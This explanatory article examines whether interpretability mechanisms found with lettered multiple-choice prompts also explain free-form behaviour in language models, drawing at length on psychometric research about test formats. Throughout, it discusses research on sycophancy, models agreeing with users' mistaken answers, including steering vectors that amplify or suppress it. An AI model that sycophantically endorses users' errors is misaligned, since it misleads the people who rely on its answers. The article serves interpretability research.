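# Do mechanisms found with multiple-choice questions explain how language models behave in free-form text?

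## What is the question, and what changes when the answer options are taken away?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a neural network produce its output. Much of the field now studies large language models, the networks behind chatbots, hoping to explain their behaviour well enough to correct it. A good deal of this work uses multiple-choice questions. The prompt contains a question with a few lettered answers, the model picks a letter, and the researchers examine the network at the moment of the choice. They often want to understand something broader, such as how a model recalls a fact or why it gives in to a user who is wrong. Users seldom give a chatbot a list of lettered answers.

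Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user against the facts, is a good example. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave models four-option science questions and added a sentence in which the user names a wrong letter. Each prompt ends with "I believe the answer is (", so the model's next output is a letter. They describe the situation as "a common failure mode in real interactions with language models". That may well be right as a description of the behaviour, but it leaves open whether the parts of the network that switch a model's answer from (D) to (B) are also at work when it writes three friendly paragraphs endorsing a user's mistake. Chen and colleagues did test other formats, repeating the experiment with short answers without letters and with two-round exchanges.

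The same gap appears when researchers try to change a model's behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) used questions with the answers (A) and (B) to find directions inside Meta's Llama 2 Chat models that correspond to sycophancy, refusal and other behaviours. They called such settings "contrived" and wrote that the method had to work outside them to be useful. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, point out that much of the evidence for this kind of control comes from constrained settings like multiple choice, while in deployment the effect has to last through a whole response. When does a finding from the multiple-choice format, where the prompt lists the candidate answers, also hold in the free-form format, where the model has to write its own?

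### Inside the network

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. After "The Colosseum is in", the token "Rome" should have a high logit, "Paris" a lower one and "carrot" a very low one. If the logit for "Rome" is 2 higher than the logit for "Paris", "Rome" is about seven times as probable. The software then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model runs only once to produce a lettered answer but a hundred or more times to write a paragraph.

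A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce logits. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers. At each token position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field's methods, writes each layer's update in two steps. The layer's attention heads add their output to the stream, and then a feed-forward block adds its own. The feed-forward block works on each position separately, while attention heads move information between positions. For instance, a head at the word "in" might copy information about location from "Colosseum" into the stream at the final position. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations.

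Each component adds its output to a sum, so researchers can measure how much any one head contributed to the logit of "Rome". They can also use a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream of an earlier layer to see which token scores highest at that layer.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. For example, one might save the residual stream at the last token of each of a thousand statements, half of them true, fit a linear classifier to 800 of the saved vectors, and test whether it can sort the remaining 200 into true and false. Success shows that the activations contain the information in readable form, but not that the model uses it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, cautions that a high score from its own probes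 can reflect something merely correlated with the property, or something the network computes after the decision.

To find out what the model uses, researchers can intervene with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes the method with three runs. In the first, the model gets the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher saves the activations. In the second, it gets "The Colosseum is in". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the value saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model now answers "Paris", that head matters for the answer.

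The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it fully restored the first run's answer:

effect = (d_patched − d_Colosseum) / (d_Eiffel − d_Colosseum)

Suppose the difference is +4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and +2 after the patch. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75.

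Activation patching only detects what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with a prompt about the Colosseum. Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the sentence finds where the model stores the language of the prompt. They add that patching results cover only the model's behaviour on the set of prompts that produced them. Read literally, this means that a head found with lettered prompts should be assumed to apply only to lettered prompts until someone tests it on others.

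A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's residual stream as it runs, to push its behaviour one way. Panickssery and colleagues obtained theirs by averaging activation differences over many pairs of answers. In one of their examples, a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. Llama 2's reply describes this as a great idea when they add the sycophancy vector, and mentions sugar and calories when they subtract it.

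Researchers use several of these tools together to describe a mechanism. They identify the components that carry particular information, explain how those components lead to the output, and support these claims with interventions.

### One question in five forms

Testers call a question without its answer options, such as "Which city is the Colosseum in?", the stem. The same stem can have answers in very different forms.

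In the lettered form, the prompt contains the stem, followed by (A) Paris, (B) Rome, (C) Athens and (D) Madrid, and ends with "Answer: (". The scorer compares the logits of the four letters and takes the highest as the model's answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) notes that the model has to settle on "Rome" and then map "Rome" to its letter, a step called symbol binding. The comparison also ignores every token except the four letters, so a model still receives a score even if it gives some other token a higher logit.

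A second form drops the letters and scores each answer's text. The prompt contains only the stem and "Answer:". The scorer appends each answer in turn, such as "Paris" or "Rome", and measures how probable the model makes it. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, calls this the completion or cloze formulation and lists its weak points. A long answer tends to be less probable than a short one because it has more tokens, and there is more than one way to correct for that. An option like "none of the above" makes no sense because the prompt doesn't list the other options.

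In the third form, the model gives a short answer and the scorer looks at its first token. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a version of this as a check on a simple task. They told the model that corn is yellow, asked what colour corn is, and expected "yellow" as the first token. Chen and colleagues instead compared the logit for the first token of the right answer with the logit for the first token of a plausible wrong answer that the model had generated. They picked wrong answers whose first token differs from that of the right one, because the two logits would otherwise be identical. First-token scoring can also miss a correct answer such as "The Colosseum stands in Rome", because its first token is "The".

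In the fourth format, the model writes a free paragraph about the Colosseum, which has to be read to be scored. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) proposes giving a second language model the reference answer and asking whether the response matches it. A behaviour like sycophancy may have no reference answer. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 1 to 10.

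The last form is a conversation. The model answers "Rome", the user says it is surely Athens, and the model answers again. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such a test, using 1,000 questions that all the tested models answered correctly at first. The user then challenges the answer, and a change from right to wrong counts as sycophancy. The models are instructed to answer concisely and without explanation, so even a conversation can consist of very short replies.

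| Form | Are the candidates in the prompt? | What the model writes | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lettered options | Yes | One letter | Highest logit among the letters |
| Text of each option | No, though the scorer has a list | Nothing of its own | Most probable continuation |
| Short answer | No | A word or a phrase | First token |
| Free paragraph | No | Dozens or hundreds of tokens | A judge, with or without a reference answer |
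| Conversation | Only if the user mentions one | Two or more replies, short or long | Comparison of the replies |

### Three changes that tend to arrive together

The table's columns can vary separately, and each gives a different reason why a mechanism might fail to carry over.

When the prompt lists the answer options, "Rome" and "(B)" are both tokens that an attention head can attend to. The model can also compare options or rule some out. Without the list, the model has to produce "Rome" from what it learned in training, and it no longer has to match an answer to its letter.

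Length matters because every token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. A model can agree with a user's mistaken claim at the start of a reply and correct it two sentences later. Researchers who want to intervene therefore have to decide where in the text to do so. For text without answer options, Hundia and colleagues considered three places from which to take the activations for a steering vector: the last token before the response, the last token of the response, and an average over the whole response.

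The readout, the rule that turns output into a score, also changes. With multiple-choice questions, it can be a logit difference, which registers small shifts. If a patch cuts the lead of (B) over (A) from 3 points to 1, the measured effect is large even though the model still answers (B). A judge who reads only the finished text may see no difference. The judge also has to score answers that fit none of the lettered options, such as a reply that gives Rome and then says the user may have a point about Athens.

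Studies that move between multiple-choice and free-form questions often change several things at once. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) describes a common procedure, which follows Panickssery and colleagues. Researchers delete the options from multiple-choice questions, let the model answer freely and have GPT-4 rate the response from 1 to 10. This is a sensible way to check whether steering is useful in practice, but it can't explain a format effect (a difference in results caused by how the answer is asked for) on its own. If steering works less well in free text, the cause could be the missing options, the longer answer or the new scoring rule.

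A researcher can make a finer comparison by leaving the options in the prompt and asking for a paragraph, or by removing them and still scoring a single token. The yellow-corn check by Wiegreffe and colleagues comes close to the second design, since the model answers with a letter when it has the options and with a colour word when it does not.

### Why researchers use lettered options anyway

The simplest reason to study multiple-choice questions is that the answer is one token, and researchers know in advance which tokens to watch. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinchilla answers such questions. They ended their prompts with an open bracket because the model might otherwise have spread its prediction over several nearly identical tokens. They also liked the task because part of it, finding the letter that matches the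 right answer, is algorithmic, and earlier attempts to trace a model's internal circuits had succeeded on algorithmic tasks.

Having one answer token also gives researchers one obvious position to study, the last token of the prompt, because whatever decides the letter has to reach the residual stream there before the model produces its output. A one-token answer also reduces the computation needed. Chinchilla has 64 attention heads in each of its 80 layers, so patching every head separately would take 5,120 runs for a single pair of prompts. With a one-letter answer, each run is one pass through the network and the score comes straight from the logits, whereas a paragraph would have to be generated in full and then read by a judge on every run. Lieberum and colleagues reduced the computation further for the lettered form. Because the components' outputs add up, they could work out each one's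 direct contribution to the correct letter from a single pass, and then patch only the most important ones.

Lettered questions also make it easy to build the closely matched prompts that patching depends on. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping a key word for a similar one rather than adding random noise, because noise may push the network into states it would not normally enter. Such swaps are easy in a multiple-choice prompt. Wiegreffe and colleagues moved the correct answer to a different position in the list, so that the same question had a different correct letter. Panickssery and colleagues matched their prompts even more closely, using pairs that were identical up to the final letter. In free text, a flattering reply and a frank one will usually also differ in length, tone and vocabulary, so comparing their activations mixes those differences with the difference in flattery.

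Because of these advantages, parts of the field use multiple choice by default. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tests steering only on 36 multiple-choice datasets, which it describes as common in prior work, and lists this restriction among its limitations. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) calls open-ended generation "the setting of ultimate interest" but uses multiple choice for most of its analysis because success in open-ended generation is hard to measure objectively.

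*Don't Lose Focus* (2026), which proposes a new steering method, works in the opposite direction. It treats open-ended text judged by a language model as the standard test, then adds multiple-choice questions to check whether the results depend on a biased judge.

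## Do multiple-choice and written-answer tests measure the same thing in people?

A machine can mark a multiple-choice exam, while written answers need trained people to read them, so examination boards have good reason to use the cheaper format if it measures the same thing. Psychologists have spent decades checking whether it does. *Effects of response format on achievement and aptitude assessment results* (Breuer, Scherndl and Ortner, 2023) combined the results of 102 such studies, most of them on school pupils and university students.

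In testing, a "construct" is the ability a test is meant to measure, and two tests have "construct equivalence" if they measure the same ability. The similarly named "constructed response" is an unrelated term for a written answer.

Two tests can measure the same ability even if people score higher on one of them. Suppose a teacher removes the answer options from a test and every student loses ten points. The written version is harder, but the students' order and the gaps between them stay the same, so it gives the same information about who knows more. Breuer and colleagues found that people score about 0.65 standard deviations higher on average when they can choose from options, but that difference alone doesn't show that the formats measure different abilities.

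Correlations are more informative because they show whether students who do well in one format also do well in the other. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. The average in Breuer and colleagues' analysis was 0.67, so scores in one format account for less than half of the variation in the other. That looks low for two tests of the same ability, but some of the disagreement would exist even if the formats were equivalent.

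### Why the raw correlation is too low

Luck affects every test score. A student may have revised exactly the right chapter, misread a question or got a strict marker, and would probably get a slightly different score on another version of the same test. Testers therefore treat a score as the sum of a true score and a random error. The reliability of a test is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores:

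reliability = Var(true score) / (Var(true score) + Var(error))

Random errors on one test have nothing to do with random errors on another. They spread out the scores on both tests without making the tests agree any more, so they lower the correlation. Charles Spearman, one of the founders of the statistics of mental testing, published a correction for this in 1904. Since the errors don't affect how the two sets of scores vary together, only the spread of each set needs adjusting. The standard deviation of the true scores is the standard deviation of the observed scores times the square root of the reliability, which gives:

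r_true = r_observed / sqrt(rel1 × rel2)

If a multiple-choice test has a reliability of 0.90, a written test has a reliability of 0.70, and their scores correlate at 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.75 / sqrt(0.90 × 0.70), or about 0.94. The observed correlation of 0.75 is close to the denominator, 0.79, which is the highest correlation the two tests could be expected to show if they measured exactly the same ability.

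The limit can be much lower for short tests. Hollingworth, Beard and Proctor (2007), in *An Investigation of Item Type in a Standards-Based Assessment*, gave pupils in Ohio a one-hour test with both kinds of question. In third-grade mathematics, the 11 multiple-choice questions had a reliability of 0.55 and the 8 open-ended questions a reliability of 0.36. With those reliabilities, the two sets of questions would correlate at only about 0.44 even if they measured exactly the same thing.

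Written sections tend to be less reliable when they contain only a few long questions and when markers disagree about scores. Hollingworth and colleagues mention an odd result from the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take after college-level courses. The multiple-choice section correlated more strongly with the written section than the written section did with itself. *Reliability and Validity of PIRLS and TIMSS* (Schult and Sparfeldt, 2016) cites an estimate from the Advanced Placement chemistry exam that an essay would need about 20 times as much exam time as multiple-choice questions to provide the same amount of information about a student of average ability.

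The correction is only as accurate as the reliabilities used to calculate it. If the written test in the example had a reliability of 0.60 instead of 0.70, the same calculation would give 1.02, which is impossible for a correlation. A corrected value near 1 may therefore mean that two tests are equivalent, or that someone has underestimated their reliability.

### Exams that contain both formats

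Researchers can also use factor analysis to test whether the two formats measure the same ability. This method models the correlations among many scores using a few hidden variables, called factors. If both formats measure the same ability, a model with one factor should fit the scores about as well as a model with one factor for each format. If written answers need a separate ability, the two-factor model should fit better.

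In an early experiment, Traub and Fisher (1977), in *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests*, kept the content constant while changing the format. They started with two sets of mathematical reasoning questions and two of verbal comprehension questions. They turned each set into a written test, an ordinary multiple-choice test and a test in the Coombs format, where students cross out the options they think are wrong. They then gave all 12 tests to 199 eighth-graders. They considered tests equivalent if they measured the same attribute, though the tests could differ in scale and in the amount of random error.

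Traub and Fisher rejected equivalence only between the written verbal comprehension test and each of its two multiple-choice versions. They found no such difference in mathematics. Their factor analysis produced two large factors, for mathematical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and three small ones. Only one small factor resembled a format factor, and only weakly. The students had also taken tests of recall, recognition, following directions and risk-taking, but these didn't correlate with the small factors as Traub and Fisher had expected. Traub and Fisher couldn't identify what made the written verbal test different.

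Bennett, Rock and Wang (1990), in *Free-Response and Multiple-Choice Items*, studied the Advanced Placement Computer Science exam. They randomly divided the data into two samples and compared the two models in each, and the one-factor model fitted better both times. They suggest that the two kinds of question may draw on overlapping skills, or that a one-year course may give students too little opportunity to develop distinct ones. If the second explanation is right, the result may not apply to experienced programmers, who have had time to become good at writing code without becoming equally good at spotting errors in it.

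Thissen, Wainer and Wang (1993) later analyzed the same exam, along with the one in chemistry, and got a slightly different result in *How Unidimensional Are Tests Comprising Both Multiple-Choice and Free-Response Items?* The written sections mostly measured the same proficiency as the multiple-choice sections. But students who did better on one written question than that proficiency predicted were also slightly more likely to do so on others.

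Schult and Sparfeldt used far more data, from two international tests of fourth-graders. PIRLS tests reading, and its 2006 data covered 119,413 children in 26 countries. TIMSS tests subjects including mathematics, and its 2007 data covered 160,922 children in 36 countries. Both tests contain multiple-choice and written-answer questions, so Schult and Sparfeldt could build a separate scale from each format. They also had school grades for the German children and checked which scale predicted those grades better.

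The written and multiple-choice scales correlated with grades almost equally, at about 0.5 in both reading and mathematics. The written scale's correlation was 0.01 higher in reading, and the multiple-choice scale's was 0.02 higher in mathematics. In reading, however, multiple-choice questions measured children near the average more precisely, while written questions were more precise for very weak and very strong readers. Schult and Sparfeldt attribute this to a shortage of good multiple-choice questions at the easy and hard ends of the scale.

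Such results probably make the formats look more alike than they would if no questions had been removed. Developers of large tests often drop questions that fit badly with the rest during trials, and some of those may be questions that would have shown a difference between the formats. Schult and Sparfeldt therefore treat their differences as a lower bound. Short tests can also miss a difference. Hollingworth and colleagues found no sign of a second ability in their reading and mathematics tests in six grades, but they warn that their procedure lacks the statistical power to detect one in a test of about 20 questions when the two abilities correlate at 0.7.

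### Separating the ability from the format

Comparing two reading tests can't show on its own how much of a score comes from reading and how much from the format. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every test a "trait-method unit" because a score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. They argued that separating the two requires measuring at least two traits by at least two methods. The table of correlations among these measurements is called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

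The small example below uses invented numbers for students who take reading and mathematics tests in both formats. The values in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Reading, multiple choice | Maths, multiple choice | Reading, written | Maths, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, multiple choice | (0.90) | | | |
| Maths, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.90) | | |
| Reading, written | 0.75 | 0.40 | (0.70) | |
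| Maths, written | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.45 | (0.75) |

Campbell and Fiske would first check that tests of the same subject in different formats have correlations well above zero. In the invented matrix, these correlations are 0.75 and 0.72. They should also be higher than 0.40, the correlation between tests that differ in both subject and format. A stricter requirement is that they exceed 0.50 and 0.45, the correlations between different subjects tested in the same format. The matrix meets all three requirements. Campbell and Fiske also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern throughout the matrix, but this can only be tested properly with three or more traits.

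In the matrix, reading and mathematics correlate at 0.50 when both tests are multiple choice and at 0.40 when the formats differ, so sharing the multiple-choice format seems to raise the correlation a little, though this is a rough estimate. If format mattered more than subject, the correlations between tests of the same subject in different formats might drop from 0.75 and 0.72 to 0.35, while those between tests of different subjects in the same format might rise from 0.50 and 0.45 to 0.70. The multiple-choice mathematics test would then best predict a student's score on the multiple-choice reading test.

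Campbell and Fiske found many real matrices that looked like this. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while ratings and test scores for the same trait correlated at 0.10 to 0.16. This suggests that much of the agreement between ratings came from the rating procedure. A researcher who saw only the ratings might have concluded that courteous children are also honest.

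How closely scores from two test formats should agree depends on why testers use both. The psychologist Samuel Messick discussed this in 1993 under the name of trait equivalence, and Stevens and Clauser summarise the idea in *Multitrait-Multimethod Comparisons of Selected and Constructed Response Assessments of Language Achievement*. If two formats are meant to measure the same trait, their scores need to agree closely, and little of the variation should come from the format. Agreement strengthens the interpretation of both tests because it shows that the trait doesn't depend on one way of asking. If the scores diverge, something irrelevant to the trait is affecting them. But testers may instead add essays to measure something that multiple choice misses. According to Stevens and Clauser, these testers should expect a more moderate correlation and need to show separately that the essays measure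 what they intended.

Stevens and Clauser's own data are some of the strongest evidence that multiple-choice and written tests don't measure the same thing. In each of two samples, they matched the records of about 4,000 children who had taken multiple-choice language tests in third grade and written a piece for a state programme in fourth grade. Both assessments were described as covering similar skills, such as word usage and punctuation.

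| Average correlation between scores | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Same skill, different format | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Different skill, different format | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| Different skill, same format | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The matrix almost completely fails Campbell and Fiske's requirements. Children's scores for word usage in the written piece correlated hardly more with their multiple-choice scores for word usage than with their multiple-choice scores for other skills. Stevens and Clauser compared ten statistical models of the data, and the best ones included factors for the two formats as well as for the language skills.

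But the assessments differed in more than format, because the children took them in different school years. All four writing scores also came from a single piece, so a child who wrote one poor piece could do badly on all four. Each scale had only three possible marks, and the averages aren't corrected for unreliability. The study shows that a writing assessment and a multiple-choice language test aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't show how much would change if someone only removed the options from a question.

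Newer statistical methods haven't made these matrices easy to interpret. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026), a proposal for extending Campbell and Fiske's framework, lists persistent problems with the models researchers now fit to them. The calculations often fail to converge on a solution, the boundary between trait and method can be ambiguous, and researchers don't agree on which model to use.

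### What students can do with the options

A student who knows the answers to 24 of 40 four-option questions and guesses the rest will get about 28 right. One who knows the same 24 but leaves the rest blank will get 24. On a written test, where lucky guesses are rare, both would get 24. Guessing has little effect on students' ranking if they all do it, but if some are more willing to guess than others, the multiple-choice test partly measures their attitude to risk.

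The average differences in Breuer and colleagues' analysis fit this account, at least where guessing is easiest. Scores were 1.51 standard deviations higher on true-false questions, which give a 50% chance of guessing correctly, than on open-ended questions. For questions with one correct answer among four or five options, the difference was 0.60. However, the true-false figure comes from only five results, and the difference did not clearly change when questions had six to ten options instead of four or five.

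Guessing may also affect comparisons between groups. Breuer and colleagues cite studies in which men guessed more often and women left more questions blank. They also describe an earlier meta-analysis by Ryan and DeMark, which found that the format made little or no difference to the gap between men and women in mathematics, science and social studies (less than 0.2 standard deviations). On language tests with written answers, women did better by 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations. Multiple-choice language tests may underestimate women, or written tests may reward an additional skill at which women did better.

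Options can also make a question easier for someone who never guesses. To solve 3x + 7 = 22 on a written test, a student has to work out that x is 5. If the options are 3, 5, 6 and 8, the student can try each number until one works. On a reading test, the options may contain hints about the passage.

Medical educators worry about whether the two formats measure the same thing because patients don't arrive with a list of possible diagnoses. One concern is cueing, which *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions* (2023), a study of undergraduate medical exams, defines as answering from hints in the question or options instead of from knowledge of the subject. The study discusses an alternative, questions that ask for one to four words. Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016), in *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, piloted such questions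 with 266 medical students, hypothesizing that they test knowledge better than a choice among options. Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026), in *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, describe the format as a promising way to reduce cueing while keeping the marking easy to automate.

Researchers disagree about how much cueing matters. *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test* (2023), another study of medical students, cites both sides. One group of critics argues that students who practise many old questions learn to rule out wrong options without understanding the topic. An earlier review accepts that options provide cues but concludes that the format affects what a test measures less than people tend to assume.

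Studies of how people reach their answers have produced conflicting results. Stevens and Clauser cite a study from 2000 in which people thought aloud while answering, and the written format led to more constructive thinking. Two other studies they cite found that people used different solution strategies in the two formats. Another, by Katz, Bennett and Berger, found no difference in strategies and attributed the format effects to reading comprehension.

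A high correlation also can't settle whether people use the same method on both tests. If every student solved equations algebraically on the written test and tried out the options on the multiple-choice test, the corrected correlation could still be close to 1, because students who are good at algebra may also be good at substituting numbers. This seriously limits the use of correlations for drawing conclusions about mechanisms. In addition, a single network doesn't provide a population of test-takers to correlate.

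### When the formats agree

Michael Rodriguez's 2003 synthesis helps explain why the studies disagree. He collected 56 correlations between multiple-choice and written scores and corrected them for unreliability. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, a 2014 review of medical exams, reports that the corrected correlations averaged 0.92 in the 21 cases where both versions used the same stem and 0.85 in the other 35. According to Breuer and colleagues, his average before correction was 0.67, the same as theirs. Their average may be somewhat low because they excluded correlations above 0.90 as outliers.

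Using the same stem also brings the scores closer together. In Breuer and colleagues' analysis, the advantage of having options was 0.52 standard deviations with matching stems and 0.88 without matching stems. This is expected, since questions with different stems may also differ in topic, difficulty and amount of reading. The cleanest experiments keep the stem fixed and assign the format at random. Schult and Sparfeldt describe two such experiments from 2011, one on language and one on an economics syllabus. The results of both could be explained without assuming a separate ability for each format, although the multiple-choice version tends to be easier in studies of this type.

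Breuer and colleagues cite Rodriguez, among others, as finding that short written answers agree with multiple choice more closely than essays do. An essay tests how well someone can organise an argument, and its mark depends more on the reader's judgement. In Breuer and colleagues' own data, people scored lower than on multiple choice by 0.73 standard deviations on essays and 0.66 on short answers, so an essay can measure something different from a short answer without being much harder.

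The exam subject may matter just as much. In *Classification Accuracy of Mixed Format Tests*, Wang, Drasgow and Liu (2016) analysed ten Advanced Placement exams, most with data from 20,000 students, and reported the corrected correlation between the two sections of each. The table gives both values for exams with two years of data.

| Exam | Corrected correlation between formats |
|---|---|
| Physics B | 0.96 |
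| European History | 0.89 and 0.92 |
| World History | 0.89 and 0.91 |
| US History | 0.91 |
| English Language | 0.81 and 0.81 |
| English Literature | 0.77 and 0.78 |

The multiple-choice and written-answer sections share about 92% of the variation in true scores in physics, but about 60% in English literature. Wang and colleagues simulated students and sorted them into the exam's five grades, once with a single-ability model and once with a model that adds a specific ability for each format. The second model put 4 to 5 percentage points more students in the right grade in English literature, but only 0.3 points more in physics. Breuer and colleagues describe an earlier review of nine studies, in which the formats seemed to measure slightly different things in writing and word knowledge, and similar things in mathematics and reading comprehension.

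Whether the two formats measure the same thing depends partly on what the question writers are trying to do. Hollingworth and colleagues quote Rodriguez's answer to whether the formats measure the same cognitive behaviour: "They do if we write them to do so". Hollingworth and colleagues deliberately avoided open-ended questions that would have worked just as well in multiple-choice form. In one of their mathematics tasks, pupils had to show their working as well as give an answer, because the state's standards required them to explain their reasoning. If such a question works as intended, it should measure something extra.

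Multiple-choice and written-answer tests are most likely to measure the same thing when they use the same question wording, the written answer is a word or short phrase, and writing well isn't part of the skill being tested. The options also shouldn't let students find the answer in a way they couldn't on the written version, such as by ruling out unbelievable choices. "Which city is the Colosseum in?" meets these conditions reasonably well if the three wrong cities are believable. Asking students to write an essay on why the Romans built the Colosseum would test something different from asking them to pick the right reason from a list.

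## What would show that a mechanism is the same in both formats?

A mechanism is an account of how one student or one network gets from a question to an answer. Even a perfect correlation between students' multiple-choice and written scores wouldn't show how any one of them does this.

### From a group to an individual

Intelligence is a latent variable, something researchers infer from scores because they can't observe it directly. People use it to explain both why Einstein came up with his theories and why some children score higher than others on a test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that test data support only the second kind of explanation.

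They imagine Einstein taking an intelligence test. He sees the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, tries out some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, and writes 13. Perception and memory play a part in this process, but intelligence is not one of its steps. Intelligence accounts for the difference between Einstein and someone who gets the question wrong. Two people with the same intelligence may also fail for different reasons, one because he loses track of a series of patterns and the other because he can't rotate shapes in his head.

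Factor analysis has the same limitation. Borsboom and colleagues describe simulations by the psychologist Peter Molenaar and others in which the number of factors behind the scores varied from one simulated person to the next. A model with one or two factors still fitted the population very well, even when most people in it had a different structure. So a single factor can fit exam data even if students differ a lot in how they answer the questions.

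Molenaar argued in 2004 that psychologists can apply group results to individuals only if the process is ergodic. Hamaker and Schuurman (2025) explain in *Ergodicity in psychology* that an ergodic process has the same statistical properties at all times and in all people. They imagine a study in which everyone feels calmer after a drink, but people who drink more are also more anxious. A researcher who saw only the correlation across people might conclude that alcohol causes anxiety. Molenaar and Campbell (2009) write in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that psychological processes rarely meet the necessary conditions.

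Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, measured how much this matters for cognitive ability. They had 101 young adults do nine speed and memory tasks on about 100 days each. They then tried to predict a person's result on one task on a given day from their results on the other eight. After long-term trends such as improvement with practice were removed, equations based on differences between people did no better on almost all the tasks than assuming that the person would perform at their own average. Equations based on that person's own ups and downs worked best.

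Researchers could make the same mistake with language models. If someone tested fifty models in both formats, the scores might correlate strongly just because larger and better-trained models tend to do better at most tasks. The correlation would be little evidence of what happens inside any one model.

The philosopher Weinberger objected to such a sharp separation in 2015, arguing that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within individuals. In his reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits this argument with spelling out the strong assumptions behind the use of latent variable models. Borsboom and Haslbeck (2024), in *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories*, go further and argue that facts about groups limit which theories about individuals can be true. For instance, the evidence that smoking causes cancer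 came largely from comparing different people.

A high correlation between formats makes a shared process more likely. Suppose a shared process would always produce one, while separate processes would produce one half the time. Someone who started with even odds should then think a shared process is twice as likely as separate ones. In practice the update should probably be smaller, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others, so separate processes would often produce a high correlation too.

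Educational testing has a separate category, called response processes, for evidence about how people reach their answers. Padilla and Benítez (2014), in *Validity evidence based on response processes*, list ways to collect it, such as asking people about their strategies, tracking their eye movements and timing their responses. Researchers seldom collect this evidence. Padilla and Benítez searched for such studies published since 1999 and selected only 63. In one, interviewers found that people living alone and people living with others used different mental processes to answer a questionnaire about family support.

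Studies of this kind can also explain why scores differ between formats. Bennett, Berger and colleagues (1996), in *Differences in Strategies Used to Solve ... SAT-Mathematics Items*, found that people answering questions without options often estimated a plausible answer and checked it against the question, a strategy more commonly associated with multiple choice. Where options made a question much easier, they often didn't include the wrong answer people first reached, so people knew they had made a mistake.

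### Five tests of transfer

Researchers can look inside a network much more closely than inside a student, and they can also change what they find there. Suppose they discover ten attention heads that carry a user's wrong suggestion to the answer when a model picks a letter. They could look for evidence that the heads do the same in free-form text in five ways:

1. **Reading:** a probe trained on lettered prompts also picks up the signal in free-form runs.
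2. **Intervention:** changing the heads' output moves free-form behaviour in the predicted direction.
3. **Ranking:** the heads that matter most in one format also matter most in the other.
4. **Size:** interventions have effects of similar size in both formats.
5. **Prediction:** a measurement inside the network predicts which individual free-form answers will show the behaviour.

This scale arranges familiar methods for comparing formats, roughly from weak evidence to strong, and is not an established one. A finding can fail an early test and pass a later one, or the reverse. In the reverse case, a probe might predict sycophantic answers very well by detecting something that merely accompanies sycophancy, and intervening on that signal would have no effect.

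In the reading test, researchers should apply the probe to free-form runs without retraining it, because a newly trained probe could succeed by finding a different signal. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen sycophantic answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5. Researchers should also vary the prompt's layout independently of its content, in case the probe responds to the layout.

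As with any probe, even an AUROC of 0.95 wouldn't show that the model uses the signal. The heads may contain the user's opinion because the model has just read it, and removing those heads may leave the reply unchanged. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) used probes to find heads linked to sycophancy and then steered them, which made the model's answers less sycophantic. In Google's Gemma 3, the 32 heads with the highest probe accuracy focused on the later part of the conversation while the model gave its second answer. The 32 with the lowest accuracy spread their attention more evenly.

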